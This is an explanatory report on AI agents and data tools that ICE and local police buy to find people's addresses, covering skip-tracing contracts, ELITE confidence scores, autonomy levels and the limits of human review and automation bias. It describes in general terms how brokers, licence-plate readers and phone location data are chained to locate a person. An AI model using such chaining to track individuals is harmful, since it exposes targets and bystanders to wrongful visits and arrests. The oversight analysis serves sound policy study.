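# Oversight of AI agents that police and immigration agencies buy to locate people

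## How police locate a person with data, and what an AI agent changes

Target location means finding out where a particular person lives, works or is at a given time, so that officers can reach them. Police do it to serve warrants, arrest fugitives and find witnesses. Immigration agencies do it to find people they intend to detain and deport. Much of this work once meant knocking on doors and watching houses. A large part of it now happens on a computer, because most adults leave an address with a licensing office, an electricity company, a bank and an employer, and other companies gather those addresses and sell access to them.

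Some agencies have begun paying for AI agents to do part of this searching. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal it is given, choosing its own steps and using tools such as database searches. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, has hired a company whose agents supposedly find people and map their relatives and associates, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. Americans often call ICE's officers agents too, but below, "agent" always means software, and "officers" are the people who make arrests.

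The method is older than the software. Debt collectors and private investigators call it skip tracing, after the "skip", a debtor who has skipped town. It means locating a person from public records, commercial databases, online information and sometimes physical observation.

### From a name to an address

Two ICE contracting documents from late 2025 describe in some detail most of the steps in locating a person. In *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, a request for information with draft terms attached, the agency asked companies how they would check addresses for lists of 10,000 people at a time. *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025) is a draft work statement for analysts who build files on individuals at two targeting centres, in Vermont and California.

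A search starts with a name and whatever identifiers the agency already holds, such as a date of birth, a Social Security number or an old address. *CLEAR Skip Tracing*, Thomson Reuters' product page for one of the large commercial databases, advertises searches that begin with as little as an out-of-date phone number.

The next step is matching, which means deciding whether a record in another database describes the same person. Different people have the same name, spellings vary, clerks mistype birth dates, and families share phones. A mistake here is hard to catch later because the address may be current and well documented but belong to a different person with the same name.

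Matched records provide possible addresses and new identifiers for further searches. ICE wants its contractors to look for changes in a person's phone numbers, email addresses, user names, aliases, utility accounts, employment and insurance, and to check credit and death records. It may also ask them to run searches on family members, friends and co-workers "through which the location of the target may be derived". These associates enter the file because they are useful for finding someone else, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything.

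The analyst usually finds several addresses and ranks them, typically by how recent each one is, how reliable its source is and whether other sources agree. Then someone verifies the best candidate. Under its draft terms, ICE expects a vendor to exhaust its databases first. The vendor may then send someone to watch the building, take time-stamped photographs and write up the visit. The vendor has 90 days to report back and should try to find a home address before accepting a workplace.

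ICE's definition of "verify" covers any observation or visit that ends in one of four results, including an inconclusive visit. An officer who reads "verified" beside an address therefore needs to know which result the vendor meant.

Last, the file goes to the officers who will act on it. At the two targeting centres, federal staff are supposed to review each file for accuracy, quality and completeness before a field office receives it.

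### Where the addresses come from

No single database holds all this. An internal ICE list from May 2024 named 115 systems and services in 11 categories, many with their own accounts and permissions, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. Some of those subscriptions may since have lapsed, but the main kinds of source are stable:

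- Government files, such as driver's licences, vehicle registrations and immigration records, give a legal name, often a photograph, and the address a person last declared. Georgetown Law's *American Dragnet* (2022) found that ICE had access to the licence data of three in four American adults.
- Data brokers are companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell access to it. They reveal addresses that people gave to businesses for other reasons. Georgetown's researchers calculated that ICE could locate three in four adults through utility records, and 404 Media's *You Opened a Credit Card. ICE Now Knows Where You Live* traced an address from a card issuer through intermediary companies to the agency.
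- Licence-plate readers are cameras that log passing or parked cars, and they reveal where a vehicle has been and when. One product joins billions of such sightings to marriage, voter and ownership records and can predict where a car may be in future, according to 404 Media's *This App Lets ICE Track Vehicles and Owners Across the Country*.
- Phone location data reveals which devices were in an area and where they went afterwards. The tool in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* can follow a phone from its owner's workplace to the owner's home.
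- Social media reveals relatives, friends, employers and habits, and sometimes a recognisable street in the background of a photograph. ICE's draft work statement allows contractors to read public posts but forbids them to interact with the people who wrote them.

None of these sources shows exactly where a person is. A licence file shows where someone said they lived, perhaps six years ago. A utility account shows who pays the bill, a plate reader locates a car, and location data locates a phone that someone else may be carrying. Police have to infer the person's whereabouts from such records, and joining the records strengthens the inference. A phone number leads to an address, the address to a vehicle, and the vehicle to a pattern of movement. But a mistake in an early link carries through to every later one.

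### Leads and confidence scores

The process produces a lead, which is information that suggests where to look or whom to investigate but is not itself offered as proof. Officers can mistake a lead for proof. A lawsuit in Denver concerns a SWAT team's search of the home of Ruby Johnson, a 78-year-old retired postal worker with no connection to the crime. In ACLU of Colorado's *Plaintiff’s Combined Response in Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2023), her lawyers wrote that a detective and his supervisor had relied on a second-hand report of a "ping" from Apple's Find My app and wrongly concluded that a stolen phone was at her address. This is one side's account, but the error it describes, treating a phone's signal as a street address, is simple and can happen without AI.

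Many systems now attach a confidence score to a lead, such as an address, to show how likely it is to be right. ICE uses a map tool called ELITE, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, that scores addresses out of 100. Cox (2026) reported in *USA* that the tool's user guide includes sample scores of 98.95 and 77.25. According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is.

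A score with two decimal places, such as 98.95, may be less precise than it looks. A score based on source and recency measures the quality of the records behind an address. It can be read as a probability only if someone has checked past results and found that, for example, about 77 of every 100 addresses scoring about 77 were correct. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. Without that check, an officer can use the scores to rank addresses but can learn very little from them about how often officers will find the right person there.

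Even a calibrated score would only estimate how likely a person is to live at an address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* argues that a score cannot by itself show that a person is inside a given home at a given time, so it fits poorly with what a judge needs to see before issuing a warrant to enter. Officers use the score to decide which addresses are worth a trip and to identify areas where several possible targets live close together.

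### A database, a fixed algorithm and an agent

Suppose the police are trying to find a man whose last known address is two years old. Three kinds of system could help, and each divides the work between person and machine differently.

With a searchable database, the officer types in the man's name and reads the results. If the old address looks out of date, the officer may try the man's phone number, notice a sister, and decide whether to look her up as well. The software retrieves records, and the officer chooses every search. Agencies can still search this way on a large scale. ICE searched one commercial database more than 1.2 million times in seven months of 2021, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation.

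A fixed algorithm replaces one judgement with a calculation that works the same way each time. *Address Score*, from the licence-plate data company DRN, is a simple example. For a given address, the formula compares how many times a camera car has visited with how many times it scanned a particular plate there, using separate counts for the last 30 days and three older periods going back a year. If the camera car passed five times this month and scanned the man's plate on four of those visits, his car will probably be there again. Anyone with the same scans can repeat the calculation. The formula can't look up the sister because it doesn't include that step.

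The police or the vendor gives an AI agent a goal ("find this man's current address") and a set of tools, such as a broker's database, a plate-reader search and a web browser. The underlying model reads the information gathered so far, chooses a tool and a query, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer or reaches a limit. For example, it might search the man's old phone number and find a utility account in his sister's name. It might then search for the sister, find a car registered to her, look up the car's plate-reader sightings, find that it spends most nights outside a third address, and report that address as his. It might take different steps for the next person on the list.

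A system that uses a language model is not necessarily an agent. In its public inventory of AI uses (*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, 2025), the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, states that ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, which is one set task repeated many times. Nor is a product necessarily an agent because its vendor calls it one. Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* interprets the contract for "AI agents" as the purchase of an analytical tool that speeds up manual work, not a system that runs independently of human oversight. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, since a buyer can cap the number of searches, withhold certain databases, or require an officer's approval before the software looks up a relative.

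When the agent does choose its own path, there is no longer one rule to inspect. Outsiders can check DRN's formula, but an agent's route depends on what it finds, so they have to examine what it did for a particular person on a particular day. The agent can also make searches cheaper. ICE's draft work statement gives an analyst three hours to develop a normal-priority lead and eight hours for a low-priority one. Those hours limit searches, though no legislature wrote that limit, because an analyst with a full queue does not look up every cousin of a low-priority target. Software that can run such searches for very little money removes the limit, and anyone who wants to keep it has to put it into a law, a contract or the software's settings.

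### An invented batch of 10,000 names

We can use one hypothetical case to compare the tools of oversight. An agency gives a vendor's AI agent 10,000 names. The agent later returns 8,000 addresses, each with a confidence score and a list of associates, having found nothing it could report for the other 2,000 names.

The case is fictional, but its size is realistic. In a request for information issued in late 2025, ICE considered caseloads of 10,000 to a million, and contractors now receive as many as 50,000 names a month each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets*, which drew on an analysis by the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit.

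An officer who opens one of the 8,000 delivered files sees an address, a number and a list of associates, but cannot tell from these which records the agent opened or why it chose that address over another. If each file lists only three associates, the agency has also acquired up to 24,000 entries about people it never asked to find.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials. They found that an event, such as a new project or a new kind of data, usually prompted oversight, which was generally not continuous once a project was approved. They argue that AI agents need continuous supervision because agents generate so many events and reach across departmental boundaries. Six interviews in one country cannot establish how American police departments behave, but they are a reason to sort the available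 oversight tools by when each one acts.

Three of them can apply before an agency buys anything. Procurement rules set conditions that a system and its vendor must meet before an agency can spend public money on it. In the US federal government, these rules include extra duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Surveillance ordinances are local laws that require public notice, a use policy and usually a council vote before police acquire or use surveillance technology. Limits on joining data restrict which databases an agency or its vendor may search together, and for what purpose. These limits still apply once the system is running.

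In human review during use, a person checks the agent's result before officers go to an address, and has the time, information and authority to reject it. An action log records each step the agent took, including the query, source, result, inference, output, time and software version. In an audit, someone who does not run the system examines its accuracy, use or effects.

The remaining tools are mostly used after something has gone wrong. Discovery lets one side in a court case, such as a criminal defendant, obtain information that the other side or a third party holds. Civil lawsuits let an injured person seek compensation or a court order against the agency, its officers or the vendor. In a public-records suit, the requester asks a judge to make an agency release documents it has withheld.

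## What agencies have bought and how much of it runs without people

How much oversight a system needs depends partly on how much of the search the software does alone, but outsiders often struggle to find that out. American contract records usually give the company's name, a price limit and a one-sentence description. Most public information about how the software works comes from the company's advertising.

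### The skip-tracing programme

In October 2025, ICE issued a request for information as market research, describing batches of 10,000 names. The programme that followed was much larger. *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), a record of the November solicitation on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, lists a full docket of about 1.5 million cases and a monthly caseload of about 50,000 last known addresses per vendor. ICE capped each contract at $281.25 million.

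ICE's solicitation originally allowed it to give contractors' staff access to internal case systems, but the agency deleted that passage nine days after publication. Contractors now work from exported case files, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. Any AI a contractor uses therefore starts with what ICE sends and has to search commercial databases and the internet for the rest.

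ICE leaves the method largely to the vendor. The solicitation allows "automated and manual" searching, and in an earlier draft ICE offered to accept off-the-shelf technology that the vendor recommended. A company could use human researchers, an AI agent or both, and ICE could receive much the same file in each case.

ICE pays contractors a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and it asked them to propose their own bonus rates, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms*. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Private Bounty Hunters Use AI to Track Immigrants*, the analysis behind The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, describes bonuses for verifying a person's location within seven or 14 days. In its draft, ICE had also proposed rewards for finishing 90% of a caseload and for keeping errors to a minimum.

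Comparing two dates is enough to measure speed, but accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to find out whether the person really lived there. The Council noted that neither ICE nor its contractors had made public how they check the data or correct mistakes. Until they do, it is reasonable to worry that the speed bonus influences contractors more than the accuracy bonus does, and a contractor trying to meet a seven-day deadline has an obvious reason to automate.

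ICE awarded the contracts in December 2025. The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025) identified 10 winners, while Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* counted 13, with contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over two years. The largest contract ceiling that The Intercept found, over $365 million, went to Capgemini Government Solutions, a federal consultancy. Its French parent company opened an internal review after officials in France raised concerns. BI Incorporated could earn $121 million for finding people whom its parent, the private-prison company GEO Group, may later detain. Fraud Inc., which could earn more than $25 million, operates from an apartment in Conroe, Texas. Its president told Scripps News that he aimed to find as many people as possible to take advantage of the bonuses.

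Those figures are ceilings, and ICE has ordered far less. In late August 2026 it placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 companies. Each order was about three times the company's first, according to *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026). Constellation Inc.'s order, for example, rose from $767,468.75 to $2,302,406.25. If the same ratio held for all 14 companies, the first round came to about $19 million and the two rounds together to about $76 million, or roughly 6% of the $1.2 billion.

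Chapin, Wriston and m. (2026) reported in *Follow the Money* that ICE originally asked the contractors to locate 1.2 million people over two years. For that many people, the full spending ceiling works out to about $1,000 each. At that price, the orders so far would cover about 76,000 people. This estimate is rough because ICE has not published the contracts, but it suggests that contractors have been handling far fewer people than the solicitation called for, or have been paid much less per person.

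### A contract for "AI agents"

AI Solutions 87 is one of the skip-tracing contractors. Its contract runs for two years from December 2025, with a ceiling of $48,491,250, according to HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000006* (2025). The official description is one sentence about providing "skip tracing services nationwide" and does not mention AI. Scripps News found that the company's address is a single-family home in Wisconsin.

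The company claims on its website that its agents "deliver rapid acceleration in finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network." 404 Media, which quoted the claim, found that ICE had already paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to The Intercept, the company also says the agents can track people autonomously.

Biometric Update disagreed, concluding from the contract's scope and the vendor's materials that ICE was buying an analytical tool and not an independent system. It also noted that ICE had not disclosed how the software works or which data it uses. Both accounts therefore rely on advertising and a limited contract record, and neither draws on direct observation of the system processing a case.

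They may also be compatible. Biometric Update stressed that the software does not decide on arrests or carry out physical surveillance, but those steps come after the search. An AI agent could choose every query for every name and settle on an address by itself, then pass the result to a person. ICE is also buying a service, so its staff may see only the finished addresses and never the software. For oversight, it matters most whether an employee of AI Solutions 87 reads each file before it leaves the company. Outsiders can't tell without the contract or the company's procedures.

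A company's name is even weaker evidence that it uses AI than its website. Chapin, Wriston and m. (2026) reported in *DHS Taps ResponseAI, an ICE Skip-Tracing Contractor, to Run Self-Deportation Contract* that ResponseAI Solutions, another skip-tracing contractor, has a $9,715,000 share of the programme, but its website describes a "Global Logistics & Emergency Response" firm. SOS International, a military contractor in the same programme, states on its website that it uses large language models in government work, which could range from drafting reports to choosing searches. The American Immigration Council described contractors as "increasingly" using AI to locate people. That is plausible, but the Council's evidence consists largely of what these companies advertise and what some of them did on earlier contracts, and it does not show how many of ICE's cases AI agents have been used on.

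### Software that ICE's own staff use

More is public about ELITE, the Palantir map tool, because a reporter obtained its manual. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes how the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets. An officer can open a dossier on each person and see an address and a confidence score for it. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government agencies. 404 Media reported that ICE uses the map to decide which neighbourhoods to raid.

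An officer using ELITE still decides where to go, but the software influences that decision by determining which addresses appear on the map and how reliable each one looks. It can do this without being an agent. If it attaches an old address to someone, that person appears in a neighbourhood they have left, and a few such mistakes on one street could make that street look like a good place for an operation.

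ICE also plans to buy an AI assistant for its criminal investigators. In a notice of 14 October 2026, the agency proposed a no-bid contract with Pen-Link, a Nebraska company that has sold investigative software since 1987 (Wriston and Barragán, 2026, *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search*). The system would combine live wiretaps, phone location signals, email, financial records, social media records and data copied from seized phones. It would also hold "tower dumps", which show all the phones that used a particular cell tower during a given period and may include many people who are not under investigation. ICE wants it to handle at least 500 simultaneous users and billions of communication records.

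Investigators would question the assistant in plain English, and it would summarise, map and chart the data and translate and transcribe recordings. ICE would require a log of every use and would bar training outside AI models on its data or its investigators' questions. In the notice, ICE said it intended to buy the assistant, named no price, and gave other companies until 26 October to show that they could do the job.

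As described, the assistant starts a search only when someone asks it a question. It could still draw important inferences. If an investigator asks where a phone's owner sleeps, the software may give a one-sentence answer based on its interpretation of several weeks of location records. The planned system would also send an alert when a phone enters a marked area, so a person would set the boundary once and the software would monitor it from then on.

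Pen-Link's products already do some of this work. Guerrero (2026) reported that a $2.9 million contract for PLX, the company's system for analysing communications, began on 1 April 2026 and could grow to $8.3 million. An earlier $2.3 million contract covered Tangles, which searches social media and other websites, and Webloc, which tracks phones through data from apps and advertising. It is unclear from the October notice whether the new system will use Webloc's data.

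Project SAFE HAVEN is harder to assess. ICE signed a $12.2 million contract for it with the defence vendor Edge Ops, according to Jacobin's *ICE Just Signed a $12 Million Deal to Track Migrants With AI* (2026). Edge Ops advertises a "question-based AI interface" that supposedly maps people's routines, habits and real-time locations and identifies potential threats. If it does all that, it makes much larger judgements about people than ELITE's address score does. But a sales description is poor evidence of performance, especially of an ability to predict who is a threat.

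ICE is still hiring people to do similar work. Wriston and Barragán reported that in September 2026 it published plans for 142 contract intelligence analysts at 24 field offices and three national centres, at an expected cost of more than $100 million. The agency apparently does not expect software to replace its analysts soon.

### What local police use

Local departments more often buy software that helps them follow events as they happen. In a real-time crime centre, staff watch camera feeds, plate-reader alerts and emergency calls together. New York City's police opened one in 2005. Atlanta's police use Fusus, which lets businesses and residents share their cameras with the department and is now owned by the police-equipment company Axon. To find a wanted person, staff might put a car's plate on a watch list. The software automatically raises an alert when a plate reader records it, and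 a person then checks the image and sends a patrol.

Some newer products come closer to skip tracing. In 2025 Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, introduced Nova, which links plate sightings with police files and other records so an officer can use a car to find a person. Police in Akron, Ohio, used Cybercheck in murder investigations. Its maker claimed it could place people near crime scenes by automatically searching online data.

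Overwatch, a product from the company Massive Blue, may be the closest thing to an autonomous agent in a local department. It creates AI personas that exchange messages with suspects online, and it doesn't search for addresses. Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for it. Later review can't take back a message that a persona has sent to a stranger, whereas an officer can ignore an address that an agent finds.

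### Why agencies want these tools

The simplest argument for automation is the size of the caseload. ICE's targeting centres allow three hours for a normal-priority lead, so 1.5 million cases would take 4.5 million hours, which is more than 2,000 people working full time for a year. An agency ordered to find that many people will look for a faster method.

Agencies also complain about scattered data. According to Latin Times, the official case for SAFE HAVEN is that one central platform would reduce reliance on many disconnected databases and tools. Scattered data is a real problem for an agency whose staff use more than a hundred systems, and fixing it could prevent mistakes. An officer who sees in one place that a person moved last year is less likely to visit the old address and frighten the family who live there now. But the platform would also make it easier to search all the data the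 agency holds on anyone, so the benefit depends on who may search it and for what.

Automated searching is most appealing when police are looking for a dangerous fugitive or a missing child. If someone has abducted a child by car, few people would want an officer to spend three hours searching databases by hand when a plate reader could send an alert within minutes. The Pen-Link plan would also help with ordinary investigations by connecting the system to a platform that warns two agencies when they are investigating the same phone number or account.

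ICE has also made a child-safety argument. In March 2026 it sought contractors for "safety and wellness checks" on an estimated 100,000 children who had entered the country without a parent or guardian, according to beSpacific's *ICE Turns to Private Industry to Track Down 100,000 Unaccompanied Children* (2026). Some of those children may well be in danger, and a check could help them. But immigrant advocates distrust the programme, and Chapin and colleagues count it among ICE's growing means of finding people for enforcement, because the companies also search for the children's caretakers. Isenberg reported that three of the skip-tracing firms also hold contracts for these checks. Families who are visited cannot easily find out what else the company does with their address.

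These arguments explain why an agency would want a fast search, but they aren't evidence that a particular product finds the right person. To show that, an agency would have to report how many addresses it received, how many of those its officers visited, and how often the person was there.

### A scale of autonomy

One way to compare these systems is to count how many of four steps software performs: choosing which sources to search, drawing an inference from the records, approving the result before anyone relies on it, and acting on it. This gives a rough scale from zero to four. An ordinary searchable database scores zero. A system that chose its own sources, inferred an address, released it without human review and sent officers there would score four.

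| System | Chooses sources | Draws the inference | Approves the result | Acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable database | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officers | 0 |
| Real-time crime centre | People, in advance | Software matches plates; staff interpret | Staff | Officers | 0–1 |
| ELITE | People, in advance | Software scores addresses | Officer using the map | Officers | 1 |
| Pen-Link assistant (planned) | Investigator; software's freedom unknown | Shared | Investigator | Officers | 0–2 |
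| Project SAFE HAVEN | Unknown | Software, as advertised | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1, if the advertising is right |
| AI Solutions 87 | Software, as advertised | Software, as advertised | Unknown | ICE officers | 2–3, if the advertising is right |
| Other skip-tracing contractors | Vendor; method unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ICE officers | 0–3 |
| Overwatch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Software sends messages; officers make arrests | At least 1 |

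The scores measure how much the software does, not how much harm it can cause. ELITE scores only one, but it can influence where ICE sends a whole team. An agent that scores three but looks for a single fugitive might affect far fewer people.

Nothing public suggests that any of the address-finding systems sends officers to a home unless a person decides to. The approval column is the least certain. Under ICE's draft terms for skip tracing, the government responds to each completed file by closing the case or asking the contractor to deliver documents. Someone presumably looks at the file then, but the terms don't require that person to check how the contractor found the address.

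Checking files would take a lot of labour at the volumes ICE has planned for. If a contractor with 50,000 cases a month spent five minutes reading each file, it would need about 26 full-time employees for that alone. In five minutes, a reviewer could notice that a birth date doesn't match, but probably couldn't retrace an agent's path through a sister's utility account and a car parked outside a third address.

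## Human review of an agent's leads

Human review is the safeguard most often proposed for AI in high-stakes work, according to Relins and Birks (2026) in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Britain's police chiefs have adopted a version that requires AI to support officers' judgement, not replace it. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) includes a warning that even this rule can backfire if officers treat the software's recommendations as objective truth. How much a reviewer protects people depends on what the reviewer can see and what happens when the reviewer rejects a lead.

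### What counts as review

A check counts as human review here only if it meets five conditions:

- The reviewer has enough time to test the file's conclusions as well as read them.
- The reviewer can open the evidence behind the address, including records that point somewhere else.
- The reviewer is competent to interpret that evidence and knows what each kind of record can and cannot show.
- The reviewer has the authority to reject the lead, and nobody sends it to officers anyway.
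- The reviewer pays no penalty for rejecting it, such as a missed target or a lost bonus.

In the earlier example, an agent traced a man through his sister's utility account and car. A reviewer who can see those steps might notice that the car is the sister's, and that she may be the one spending nights at the third address. With only the address and a score of 91, the reviewer would have no grounds for disagreeing.

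Agencies often count two weaker practices as review. A supervisor may sign off a whole batch of leads at the end, which records who is responsible but doesn't show that anyone checked any of the addresses. A policy may instead state that the software's output is "only a lead", so officers must find other evidence before they act. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't give officers the time or records they need to follow it. It may also help an agency argue that the software is not a "principal basis" for its decisions.

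### How many mistakes get through

Neither ICE nor its contractors have published an error rate, so suppose that 15% of the 8,000 addresses in the hypothetical batch, or 1,200, are wrong. At five minutes a file, checking all 8,000 takes about 667 hours, or about 95 working days for one person reviewing seven hours a day.

If the reviewers catch half the mistakes and reject nothing else, they approve 7,400 addresses, of which 600 are wrong. About one in 12 approved addresses is then wrong, down from about one in seven before the review, but as many as 600 households could still get a visit meant for someone else. Reviewers will also reject some correct addresses. If they reject 5% of the 6,800 correct ones, the agency loses 340 usable leads, and a supervisor may ask reviewers to be less strict.

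Evidence from a Los Angeles court suggests that hurried reviewers can miss many errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases that the court had decided against people by default, usually because they never responded. Court staff had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files averaging 55 pages. The researchers found that 32% of the cases contained errors that the company suing should have had to correct before judgment, and another 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused judgment altogether.

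The audit doesn't prove that haste caused those errors. But the law students who helped with it worked from detailed guidelines and took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, one reviewer would need nearly 270 working days to review the batch of 8,000.

An agent could easily get 15% of addresses wrong even if it were good at each step. In the sister example, it matches the man to a phone number, the number to a utility account, the account to his sister, the sister to a car, and the car to an address. If each of these five steps is 95% reliable and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 77% (0.95⁵). Roughly 1,800 of the 8,000 files would then contain at least one mistake, though a few of those might still lead to the right address by luck.

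In practice, the steps are not independent, because each one starts from the result of the one before. When mistakes tend to occur in the same files, fewer files contain any mistakes. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, the share of flawless files is between 75%, if no file contains more than one mistake, and 95%, if the mistakes always occur together. The 77% figure for independent steps is therefore close to the worst case.

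Mistakes are harder to spot when the records agree with each other. If the agent starts with a different man of the same name, all the later records may agree because they all belong to him. Two data brokers may also list the same outdated address because one bought it from the other. A reviewer who looks for agreement between records would probably approve both files. A reviewer with only five minutes may do better to concentrate on the first match, comparing the birth date, photograph and earlier addresses before looking at anything the agent found later.

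### How people respond to the software's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). None of the experiments below involved officers checking an agent's search for an address, so they are only indirect evidence.

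The study closest to American law enforcement is a survey of 1,019 people with experience in policing or the law. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, asked them to predict whether a defendant would commit another felony. They then gave each participant a second opinion, supposedly from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant. The advice was the same in each case, but participants gave the algorithm 6% more weight than the judge. Still, 79% of participants moved less than halfway from their own prediction towards whatever advice they received.

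In another scenario, the same participants imagined deciding whether to issue a warrant to search a suspect's home. A facial-recognition match persuaded them about as much as an eyewitness did, and both raised support for the warrant by about 5% compared with an anonymous informant. Some participants wrote that they didn't trust the software but still said they would probably issue the warrant. So an agency can't learn much about how its officers will use a tool by asking whether they trust it.

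Other officials often override software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges followed one risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Several other studies found that people frequently rejected algorithmic advice. Dutch researchers found that police officers trusted an AI system only when it confirmed what they already thought, even when it explained its recommendation, according to ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023). An officer who already suspects that a man is staying with his sister may therefore accept a weak lead to her house and reject a better one to somewhere else.

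Confidence labels that contain no useful information can also influence people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

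The researchers suggest that military training and exposure to AI helped the cadets. That may be true, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so these descriptions were no guide to accuracy, though it is usually reasonable to trust a well-tested system more. An uncalibrated address score could mislead an officer in the same way.

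*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether confidence scores affect how people judge facial recognition candidates. Its 149 participants, all members of the public, saw a photograph of a criminal suspect beside three presumably innocent candidates, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants thought the candidate given the 98 score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify him as the culprit.

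Biographical details had a stronger effect. In a separate task, the candidate whom the researchers had randomly described as guilty of similar crimes received 51% of the mistaken identifications, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The two tasks used different faces, so the results don't show whether biographical details influence people more than numbers do. But an agent's file may contain many details about relatives, old arrests and former homes, which could make a poor match seem convincing.

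Reviewers of a mostly accurate system also get used to approving its output. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports face-matching experiments in which only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the software's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision, but they leaned towards answering "match" when they saw only the decision. In the invented batch, 85 of every 100 addresses are right, so a reviewer who approves every address will usually be correct.

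Reviewers may also accept more wrong leads if rejecting one takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions, participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions if they had to correct the errors they flagged. An agency could create the same problem by letting reviewers approve an address with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it.

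Results also depend on the reviewer. Sceptics caught more errors in that experiment. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was wrong half the time. Overall, it made no difference whether the guidance supposedly came from AI or from people. But among participants told it came from AI, those with favourable views of AI also did worse.

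*Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (Lee, 2025) reports an experiment in which police officers predicted whether young offenders would be rearrested, before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. When officers could see the offenders' race, they initially predicted higher rearrest rates for Black offenders. Black officers lowered their predictions significantly after seeing the estimate, while white officers barely changed theirs. Because the estimate moved some officers away from a biased judgement, an agency shouldn't measure the quality of review only by how often its staff disagree with the software.

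Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Officers who have to act on a lead may be more careful than these workers, and police records offer a way to check whether they are.

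### Facial recognition and the "only a lead" rule

Facial-recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. Many American police departments have policies that treat a match as a lead and require officers to corroborate it. Washington Post reporters identified 75 departments that used the software and obtained records from 40 (*Arrested by AI*, 2025). The records of 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of these departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

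These figures count departments, not arrests, and the 23 may not be typical. Nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person, so the records can't provide an error rate. They do show that in many departments a written rule did not make officers corroborate every match.

Christopher Gatlin's arrest in the St. Louis area shows how this can happen even when several people handle a case. The city's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and that officers should not use them as the only basis for a decision. A detective ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask through the software, which returned several names, including Gatlin's. Police showed Gatlin's photograph to the victim, who had a brain injury and had said he remembered almost nothing about the attack. The victim first pointed to another man, but a detective steered him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin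 spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

A witness also picked Gatlin, which formally corroborated the match, but the software had selected him because he looked like the attacker, and a witness might choose him for the same reason. Officers who use an agent could make a similar mistake by "confirming" an address in a database the agent had already searched.

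People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a correct match. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after facial recognition correctly identified him in bank footage. He had been at the bank that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. According to his lawyer, police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction. An agent could likewise find the correct home of someone who should not have been on the list of people to locate.

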